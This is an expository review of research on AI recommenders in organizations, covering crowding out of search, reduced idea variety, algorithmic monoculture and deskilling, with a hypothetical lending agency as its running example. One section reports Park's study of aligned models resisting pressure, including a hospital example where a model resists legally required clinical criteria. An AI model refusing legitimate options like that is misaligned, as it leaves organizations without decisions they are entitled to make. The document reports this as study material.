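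Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production*, model $n$ people who divide their time between searching for knowledge themselves and copying what others have found. A person who spends a fraction $q_i$ of the time searching receives

$$\pi_i = w q_i + (1-q_i)\,\theta \sum_{j \neq i} q_j.$$

Here $w$ is the return to searching and $\theta$ measures how easily knowledge passes between people. When copying yields more than searching, people search less, which leaves less to copy. Search settles at $q = w/(\theta(n-1))$, where both yield the same return and everyone receives $w$. They would have received the same if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

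Denrell and colleagues then suppose that people need some knowledge of their own before they can use anyone else's, a requirement called absorptive capacity. In the simplest version, someone who searches a fraction $q_i$ of the time gets only that fraction of the normal return from copying. With $w = 0.5$, their formulas give the following results.

| Ease of copying, $\theta(n-1)$ | Own search, if anyone can copy | Payoff | Own search, if copying takes knowledge | Payoff |
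|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 68% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.88 |

When anyone can copy, doubling the ease of copying halves people's own search and leaves nobody better off. People search much more if copying requires knowledge, and making copying easier then raises payoffs. An obstacle to copying can therefore improve the overall result.

The result depends on how people divide the work. In one of Denrell and colleagues' examples, one person does all the searching and everyone else copies. Adding an obstacle there produces no extra search and only reduces each copier's payoff from 1 to 0.9. In another version of the model, searching takes effort and copying takes none. The fall in search then does no harm, because people end up with as much knowledge as they would have had alone, with less effort.

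In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Liu, Denrell and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and warn that easy reuse can reduce independent exploration. The model itself contains no AI. In the model, copying becomes less rewarding as people search less, which limits how far search can fall. But a recommender trained outside the lending agency would remain just as useful on familiar cases after every officer had stopped searching. Crowding out could therefore go further with AI than the model implies, while doing the agency less harm at first.

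More accurate AI could make the problem worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to a shared stock of general knowledge when they work out their own case. Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, but AI advice about the case reduces the effort that produces both. Beyond some point, greater accuracy can therefore lower welfare. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it where people must keep learning, as in professions with mandatory training. AI that contributes new knowledge also makes a collapse of shared knowledge less likely, although the stock still shrinks unless that contribution is very strong.

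### When AI makes exploration cheaper

The argument so far applies when AI replaces human search, but AI can also make that search faster. Suppose that testing a new way to judge traders takes an officer 40 hours, mostly spent assembling old files and calculating what would have happened. If AI reduces this to four hours, officers who spend half as much time on exploration as before can still run five times as many tests. An observer who counted only hours would report crowding out, even though the officers were testing more.

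In Battu's model, AI of this kind makes $\alpha$ negative, so more use raises exploration. This could rescue an organization that was failing without it. With baseline exploration of 0.45, no positive level of capacity can last. If AI used at half intensity raises exploration to 0.55, capacity can hold at 0.71, provided it is still above 0.29 when the organization adopts the AI. Understaffed agencies whose officers never had time to experiment may be in this position, and for them an organization full of curious experts is not the relevant comparison.

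The board game Go offers historical evidence that AI can stimulate human search. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using a Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the alternatives. After programs surpassed the best humans in 2016, players made better decisions. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

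Some of this novelty may be imitation, since a player who copies a surprising move from a program adds something new to the record of human play without having searched for it. The study also compares play before and after the programs appeared, with no unexposed group for comparison, because the change reached all professionals at the same time. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that superior AI necessarily makes people cling to what they know. Go also differs from lending in ways that favor exploration. Players must choose their moves without assistance during a game, so they have to understand what they learn from the program. They can also have it evaluate any alternative immediately, while a loan officer waits years to learn whether a trader repaid and never learns whether the traders the agency refused would have.

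Evidence from organizations is more mixed. Sturm studied a group of traders who worked alongside a machine-learning system that also traded. The traders and the system learned from each other, and together they outperformed either alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, found that people and AI could play complementary roles in creative problem solving. Neither result shows whether the people involved would search more or less on their own after several years.

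Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*, surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia. Firms that were better at spotting opportunities reported more experimentation with AI, which was associated with better innovation performance. But the data are the executives' own reports, and the survey asked about exploration that uses AI, so a firm could score highly even if its staff had stopped exploring in any other way.

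There is also some evidence of withdrawal. Battu cites del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that large language models reduced public knowledge sharing on question-and-answer sites. People who stop posting may still investigate problems privately, so this is closer to a loss of shared knowledge than to a loss of exploration. MIT Sloan (2026) studied a healthcare organization where staff seldom resisted generative AI openly but often withdrew from the repeated experimenting and reviewing needed to make the tools useful. The successful projects had organized support that kept medical and other experts involved, while the technology's capability did not distinguish them from the failed ones. The organization now uses 141 AI tools across its departments.

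These findings are easier to reconcile if how people use AI matters more than how much they use it. Business Report's *Why AI won’t drive innovation without the right skills* describes a study in which AI mainly raised the creativity of employees who questioned its output and reworked their ideas, while those who accepted its first answer gained little. However, none of these studies compared an organization's own exploration over several years with that of a similar organization without a recommender. The hypothesis that AI recommenders crowd out search is well developed, but there is little direct evidence for it.

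### Ways to protect search

An organization can ask people to think before they see an AI recommendation. Liu, in *Why making AI too easy to use is a risk for business*, suggests that a system could require an analyst to upload a hypothesis and a list of variables before it produces a risk assessment. Liu calls this strategic friction and would reserve it for work where staff need to learn, since it would only slow routine tasks. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* supports such pauses on the related ground that people tend to fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may be wrong.

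At the lending agency, an officer could record the most likely reason a trader might default before seeing the score. But a busy officer can type "unstable income" into every file. The exercise would soon become a formality unless the agency used the answers, for instance by discussing the cases in which the officer and the recommender gave different reasons.

Keeping some people at a distance from the recommender also protects search. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), Fang, Lee and Schilling simulated organizations divided into semi-isolated groups. Moderate contact between groups gave the best final results, because good ideas could spread without making everyone think alike too soon. Benner and Tushman (2003) similarly proposed that firms keep exploratory units separate from those governed by process management. If five independent teams each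 have a 10% chance of finding a better way to judge traders, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If all five start from the same recommendation, that chance may be little more than 10%.

March's simulation also shows why such an arrangement is unlikely to arise on its own. A mixture of fast and slow learners produced more final knowledge than a uniform group with the same average speed. But the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge while the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a reason to choose to learn slowly. The agency would need to assign officers to the independent group and judge them by what they discover as well as by their error rate. Hiring can also help, but March warned that newcomers explore less if they already think like the organization. Recruits who learned lending from the same recommender might therefore add very little new knowledge.

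Officers who work independently of the recommender may make more errors. Suppose they are wrong on 8% of files, compared with 5% for everyone else. If they handle 500 of the agency's 10,000 applications a year, they will make 40 errors instead of 25, and the 15 extra errors will affect businesses. The agency could reduce this harm by showing these officers the recommendation after they record a decision and letting them revise it. It would still have 500 independent judgments to compare with the recommender's.

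## The range of alternatives an organization considers

An organization can search as much as ever and still choose from a narrow range, either because its ideas are all of one kind or because most of them never reach the people who decide. A narrow range makes a recommender's mistakes harder to catch, since people often see that a recommendation is poor only when they can compare it with something better.

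### From the options that exist to the one chosen

Suppose the lending agency could respond to a market trader's loan application in eight ways: approve it, refuse it, lend less, lend in two stages, let repayments follow the trading year, ask for a guarantor, ask for supplier records or invite the trader to reapply after the busy season. These are the options that exist. Someone at the agency, or the recommender, has produced five of them, and these are the options generated. The officer compares only approval and refusal. Those two form the considered set, the alternatives that decision-makers compare before they choose.

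The remedy for a missing option depends on why it is missing. If nobody has thought of seasonal repayments, the agency needs more ideas. But more ideas won't help if a manager proposed such repayments last year and the officer's screen still offers only "approve" and "refuse".

A recommender can act at every stage. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), by a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, lists four things AI does for managers: sorting incoming cases, proposing actions, summarizing long documents and answering what-if questions. Sorting determines which cases get any comparison of options. If a trader's file goes straight to the refusal pile, the considered set contains only refusal. Proposals add to the options generated, while rankings and summaries mostly affect the considered set. An officer may read only the top three proposals, and may not think of seasonal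 repayments if a summary omits the trader's note about the festival season.

The same system can therefore increase the number of options an organization has while reducing the number it compares. For example, an agency whose recommender produces 40 proposals may compare fewer options than it did before if its officers read only three of them.

### Measuring variety

A simple count overstates variety when most of the options are alike. The effective number of kinds corrects for this. If a share $p_i$ of the proposals belongs to kind $i$, then

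$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad N = 2^H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits and $N$ is the effective number. Twenty proposals spread evenly over five kinds have an entropy of 2.32 bits and an effective number of 5. If 16 of them are of one kind and each other kind has one, the entropy is 1.12 bits and the effective number is about 2.2, although all five kinds are still present.

The result depends on who defines the kinds. An agency that files both smaller loans and seasonal repayments under "modified approval" will report less variety than one that separates them. In most experiments on ideas, researchers avoid this problem by using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then average the distance between pairs of texts. For the 20 proposals, a cruder pairwise measure is the chance that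 two random draws differ in kind, which is 80% in the even set and 35% in the lopsided one.

Low variety isn't necessarily a fault. Sixteen proposals may be of one kind because that kind is best, and one good alternative is enough to correct a recommender if somebody notices it. Variety helps most when an organization doesn't know which kind of proposal will work, for instance because its usual kind has just failed.

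### Better ideas that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and close to zero for the most creative.

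The stories also became more similar to the rest of the group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are modest, at about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI.

The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a 2025 brainstorming study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch in which participants invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across five experiments, the variety of ideas fell significantly in 37 of 45 comparisons. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

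Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that the 2025 study reanalyzed data from earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues report in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* that raters in those experiments judged the ChatGPT-assisted answers 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations more creative. The same answers can be rated more creative and still repeat one another, because raters score one idea at a time and repetition shows only when someone compares the ideas.

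Terwiesch and colleagues measured both the appeal and the similarity of product ideas, comparing 200 that business students had produced in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 generated, all for products costing up to $50. Potential customers gave the students' ideas an average purchase probability of 40.4%, compared with 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas and 49.3% when the model had first seen good examples. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. But GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity between two ideas of more than 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the students. At least 80% of that gap remained after software rewrote all the ideas in the same style, so the difference was mainly in the ideas themselves.

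The lost variety may have had little commercial value. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 proposed, the less customers wanted to buy it. Students produced most of the novel but unpopular ideas, while students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and popular. A company looking for one product to sell next year would do well to use the model. Variety may matter more to an organization trying to find out why its usual method fails, because a popular idea of the usual kind may have the same fault.

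Newer models usually made more varied proposals than the original GPT-4. On a scale of variety, the students scored 0.773, the 2023 GPT-4 scored 0.585, and the 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756. However, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 0.495, partly because it kept proposing desk organizers.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which used newer open-weight models, though not the strongest available by the end of that year. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. The second task resembles diagnosing a faulty recommender. For the vanishing stars, people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers all involved dark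 matter, in the form of a sheet, a sheet of living organisms or a living wave.

AI assistance generally raised quality, but variety declined as more people used the same model, most steeply when they copied its answer. Variety also depended heavily on how people and the AI divided the work. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, explanations were more varied than those people produced alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing. A recommender may therefore narrow the agency's thinking less if it suggests possible explanations to an officer than if it turns the officer's notes into a finished assessment.

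### When AI widens the range

AI can also increase variety by adding options that people would have missed, as it did in professional Go. Its effect depends partly on how many people use it. Nguyen and colleagues express the variety of a whole group, when a fraction $x$ uses AI, as

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}.$$

Here $D_H$ is the average difference between two answers by people working alone, $D_A$ the difference between two AI-assisted answers, and $D_{HA}$ the difference between one of each. If these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65, variety rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61, when a quarter of the group uses AI, because the AI's ideas differ from everyone else's. It falls to 0.58 when half the group uses AI and to 0.40 when everyone does. Several of the curves in the experiment also peaked at partial use. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them by mixing answers from separate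 groups, so the curves don't show what happens when people choose whether to use AI.

How people prompt the model matters too. Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas they got from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in several ways with the students' ideas and with a pool of ideas drawn equally from four vendors' models.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Pool of four vendors' models | 0.763 |
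| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, asked for long lists | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The personas were imaginary customers, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Using them was nearly as effective as using the pool, but asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the results shared the same features, especially scents.

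The bottom row is the most worrying for organizations. A model can avoid repeating itself within one long list, but not across separate conversations. If 50 officers each ask the same model for one explanation of the problem with market traders, they may get much less variety than one officer who asks for 50 explanations.

Mixing vendors helped less than the table suggests. The four models in the pool scored between 0.682 and 0.756 on their own, and the pool was barely more varied than the best of them. Pooling mainly protected against picking a narrow model by accident. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* is more pessimistic, reporting that different chatbots tend to give similar answers. But *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining two prompting strategies, one of which had the model reason in steps, produced more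 varied ideas than people did. Language models can therefore produce varied ideas, but an organization has to work to get them.

An organization could also generate more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and it was still falling at 1,000. The hardest student idea to match was still 0.711 from the nearest AI idea. But generating more ideas widens only the set of options generated, not the set considered. If the agency's officers read ten of 1,000 proposals and the recommender picks those ten, the options they consider depend on its ranking.

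### Seeing the recommendation first

Asking people to think before they see a recommendation is one way to protect search, and it might also protect the variety of their ideas. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared writers who used a language model from the start with writers who first thought of ideas alone. Those who started with the model produced ideas more similar to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65. They also wrote fewer supporting ideas, 3.9 against 5.6, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The variety of participants' ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment had only 60 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

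Order also matters for summaries. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after seeing an AI summary and reviews by other users. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came first, but the reviews had the same influence in either position. This suggests that an officer who reads the trader's bank statements before the recommender's summary should depend on the summary less.

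Advice can still sway people who have already formed a judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate (a weight of 0.51), so an expert who first said 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically settle near 40%. They shifted both when the advice would improve their estimate and when it would worsen it, and time pressure seemed to make the shift larger.

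Moving halfway toward the advice can be sensible, because the average of two equally accurate estimates with independent errors is more accurate than either one. If the experts made a mistake, it was failing to tell good advice from bad. A lending decision leaves less room for compromise, because an officer can't approve half an application unless the agency offers smaller loans.

### What a model will not recommend

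A vendor's choices can exclude some recommendations before an organization uses the model. Vendors train models to favor values such as safety and honesty, a process known as alignment. Park calls the recommendations a model can still produce after this training its behavioral feasible set, and argues that a customer's prompts can move the model within that set but not expand it.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the level, or stop and find the cause. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from a financial crisis and from competitors. The table shows how often a model initially favored the option closer to vendors' stated values, and how often pressure then changed its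 majority answer.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favored the value-aligned option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama versions share the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from the additional training. The training also changed which group the models ranked first. When Park asked them to rank five groups affected by a business decision, the earlier version put shareholders first in 69% of answers and the later one in 28%. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The weights given to the five groups remained about as unequal as before.

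Park also derives a threshold for how far a model must move to change its majority answer. If it initially favors an option with probability $p_0$, the minimum distance, in a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is

$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

This threshold is 0.51 when $p_0$ is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. For the aligned Llama, reversals were rarer at higher thresholds, occurring in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest thresholds and none of the nine with the highest. This supports a hard limit less than it may seem to, because an answer that starts near 50% would cross 50% more easily than one that starts near 100% even if there were no hard limit.

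The experiment shows that these models tend to keep their recommendations under brief pressure, but not that they are unable to recommend the other option. The pressure consisted of short statements, such as a warning of likely bankruptcy, that gave the models no new facts about the contamination. A good human adviser might also refuse to change a safety recommendation to satisfy impatient shareholders. Park supplied both options, so the models' recommendations did not keep a manager from seeing either one. The manager would consider fewer options only if they saw nothing except the recommendation.

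The results still matter for correction, because an organization may have sound reasons to choose an option its model resists. Park gives the example of a hospital legally required to allocate scarce treatment by clinical criteria, while its model treats those criteria as discrimination. Staff would have to produce the alternative themselves. Park also suggests that organizations may prefer to delegate their most contested decisions, since a firm answer from a model lets them avoid an argument, and may then lose practice in settling such conflicts, though the experiments did not test this.

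### When many organizations use the same recommender

The range of alternatives can also narrow across organizations when many of them rely on one system, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

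In a small example, two employers each hire one person from the same three applicants, two good and one bad. They choose one after the other, in random order. Each can use either its own reviewers, whose errors are independent, or a recommender available to both.

| How often the evaluator ranks the bad applicant | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reviewers | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Shared recommender | 5% | 37% | 58% |

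The recommender is better than the employers' own reviewers at both ends of the ranking. If both employers use it, the first makes a good hire 95% of the time. The second must take the recommender's next choice, which is good only 63% of the time. If they use separate reviewers, the first makes a good hire 85% of the time. The second does so 74.5% of the time, because it has an independent opinion of the remaining candidates. A thousand pairs of employers would make 1,595 good hires with their own reviewers and 1,580 with the recommender.

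Neither employer would gain by going back to its own reviewers alone while the other kept using the recommender. It would hire well about 78% of the time, compared with 79% if it kept using the recommender too. The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate recommender would remove it.

Errors that organizations share can hurt the people affected much more than independent errors do. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good traders, independently of each other. All five would refuse only one good trader in 100,000. If they all adopt the same model, and it wrongly refuses 5%, one good trader in 20 can't borrow from any of them. The lenders also lose a way to discover the mistake, since no competitor is lending successfully to the traders they refuse.

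A large study of scientific research also found evidence of narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. The papers covered six disciplines, including physics, biology and medicine, and dated from 1980 to 2025, according to Physics World. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

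These are associations, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in funding, ambition or field. Much of the period also predates chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about people following AI advice. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* suggests a more likely explanation, that AI draws research toward areas with plenty of data. Plentiful records of monthly income could likewise keep the lending agency focused on its usual method.

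### Narrower output and narrower imagination

Most of these experiments measure what people produced with AI, not what they could have thought of without it. A writer who accepts GPT-4's plot may have had a different one in mind. If people still have their own ideas, an organization could recover its variety by switching the recommender off. But if they have come to think of fewer kinds of options, the loss would persist even without the recommender. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that researchers at the University of Southern California argue chatbots are standardizing thought as well as language. Their argument appears in an opinion paper, though, and doesn't rest on a test of people working without AI.

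In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days, then tested everyone without it the day after the last session and again about a month later. The ChatGPT group produced more creative work while it had the tool but lost that advantage afterward. Its answers, however, remained more alike than the other group's. Average similarity was about the same in both groups at the start (0.35 and 0.36). In the final test, which asked for unusual uses of a sponge, it was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the other group.

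A single task with 61 students is weak evidence for a lasting effect, and some of them may have continued to use ChatGPT during the month. The individual results also complicate the idea that ChatGPT narrowed the students' imagination. Former ChatGPT users named an average of 5.4 categories of use for the sponge, compared with 4.3 in the other group, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, more of the former ChatGPT users thought of the same categories as one another.

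An organization could easily miss such a change. Suppose ten loan officers each list three possible reasons the recommender misjudges market traders. The agency has 30 explanations to test if no two lists overlap, but only three if all the lists match. A manager who assessed the officers one at a time would find them equally imaginative in both cases.

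## The skill to judge a recommendation

An officer who can think of several reasons a recommendation might be wrong still has to work out whether any of them applies to the file they are reviewing. That takes skill, which may weaken if the recommender does most of the judging. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, or the failure of newcomers to acquire it.

Suppose the lending agency's officers catch fewer errors five years after it adopts the recommender. They may be reading files less closely because the recommender is usually right. They may have forgotten how to interpret a trader's bank statements. Or the officers who knew how may have left, and their replacements may never have learned. Studies often don't distinguish these causes, though the remedies differ. An officer who reads less closely could improve immediately by paying more attention. One who has forgotten needs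 practice, and one who never learned needs a teacher, who may be hard to find once the experienced officers have gone.

Testing people with the recommender switched off can help distinguish reduced effort, forgetting and failure to learn. Officers who had only been making less effort should do about as well as before, provided they try, while those who had forgotten the skill would score lower. A failure to learn would show only among recruits who trained with the recommender.

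### Doing a task and checking it

Most studies test whether people can still do a task without AI, but overseeing a recommender means checking an answer that already exists. How closely these skills match depends on the work. Endoscopists search the bowel for growths, and their software marks the ones it detects. To catch a growth the software missed, they have to find it themselves, so a test of unaided detection comes close to measuring the skill that oversight needs. A loan officer, however, can notice that a recommender has misread seasonal income without being able to calculate a default risk by hand. Losing the ability to calculate it would count as deskilling, but the officer might still correct as many errors as before.

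Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, make a similar distinction for programming. They argue that supervising AI-written code requires debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it, and that remembering exact syntax matters less. They therefore left code writing out of their test, which makes their results more relevant to oversight than results from a test of writing code without AI would be.

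### Less effort while the AI is on

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each for a software engineering job. Some had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and knew which one they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. The recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with the better AI worked faster and delegated more to it.

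The experiment was too short for the recruiters to forget how to read a resume, so it shows reduced effort rather than lost skill. It also doesn't show that an organization should buy a worse recommender. An AI that is right 99% of the time leaves little to correct, and recruiters who don't know how accurate their AI is may behave differently.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports a more extreme result from five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 people. The experiments used questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, 35% of responses without AI amounted to "I don't know", compared with 1% when the advice appeared automatically. Across the unpaid conditions, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time and people without it 27.5%, yet average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. Paying people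 for accuracy made them more accurate and more willing to admit they didn't know. This suggests they still had some judgment to use, though nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

Officers who put less effort into checking files can let errors through even if they still know how to check. If the reduced effort lasts for years, they could also forget how, for lack of practice.

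### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from a study of 19 endoscopists at four centers in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before detection software came into routine use and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

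The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomized and covered only three months on either side, so different patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. The doctors also had the software on some days and not on others. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that exposure to such software can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. This explanation sounds more like reduced effort than forgotten technique.

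In a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was precancerous, so the levels in the table are not comparable between countries.

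| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. Six of the 13 doctors detected less afterward, five detected more and two were unchanged. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur while doctors use AI and fade once they stop.

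The trial can't confirm this, because it didn't measure unaided detection during the AI period. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap and a modest lasting loss would fit both. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor would find a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

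Pedersen and colleagues also cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline in the three years or so after they started using AI. Doctors who were already good at detection improved. But skill can grow over three years for other reasons, such as ordinary experience, and that growth could hide a loss caused by AI.

### Whether newcomers learn

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), two groups worked on the same unfamiliar logic puzzles. One group saw a machine-learning system's predictions for the first half and then lost them without warning, while the other had no help throughout. The group that had used the predictions did worse after losing them, especially those who had trusted them blindly. Since nobody knew the puzzles beforehand, these people had failed to learn a new skill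 rather than lost one they already had.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 programmers who used a programming library that was new to them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

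Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 35% | 22 min |
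| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 min |

People chose their own approaches, so those who scored well may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The groups were also very small. Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, and they were told to finish as fast as possible, which would discourage anyone from stopping to learn.

Reports from working engineers suggest the same. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now writes about three-quarters of new code at Google, which then goes to engineers for approval. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), engineers said that they now learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially, and that they trust AI-written code more than code written by people. They also said they were getting better at designing software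 and directing AI agents, which may be a sensible trade. But the study infers that they are reading code less, and supervising an AI requires that skill.

### When novices keep what they learned with AI

Several studies found no such loss. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who learned to program with an AI code generator did as well without it as beginners who had never used one. A week later, the AI group scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

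*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the AI and kept some of this gain during outages. Less experienced agents also began to communicate more like the best ones. The evidence for lasting skill is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from unplanned outages at one firm.

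*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest contrary evidence. It reports a set of experiments in a Chinese teaching hospital in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged 30 new scans. The researchers randomly assigned 336 of them to have AI in the workshop, while judging the new scans, in both or in neither. In the workshop, the AI outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features such as volume and location.

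| AI in training | AI during diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Novices who had trained with AI were more accurate without it than novices who had trained the ordinary way. In a second experiment, with 240 other novices, using AI for the first 15 scans improved their unaided performance on the next 15.

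The first experiment also tested whether novices could catch the AI's mistakes, and training with AI did not help them do so. The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Among novices who had the AI's advice, those who had trained with AI rejected its answer on these five scans 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. On the 25 scans where the AI was right, training with AI did help, reducing mistaken rejections from 22.8% to 15.5%.

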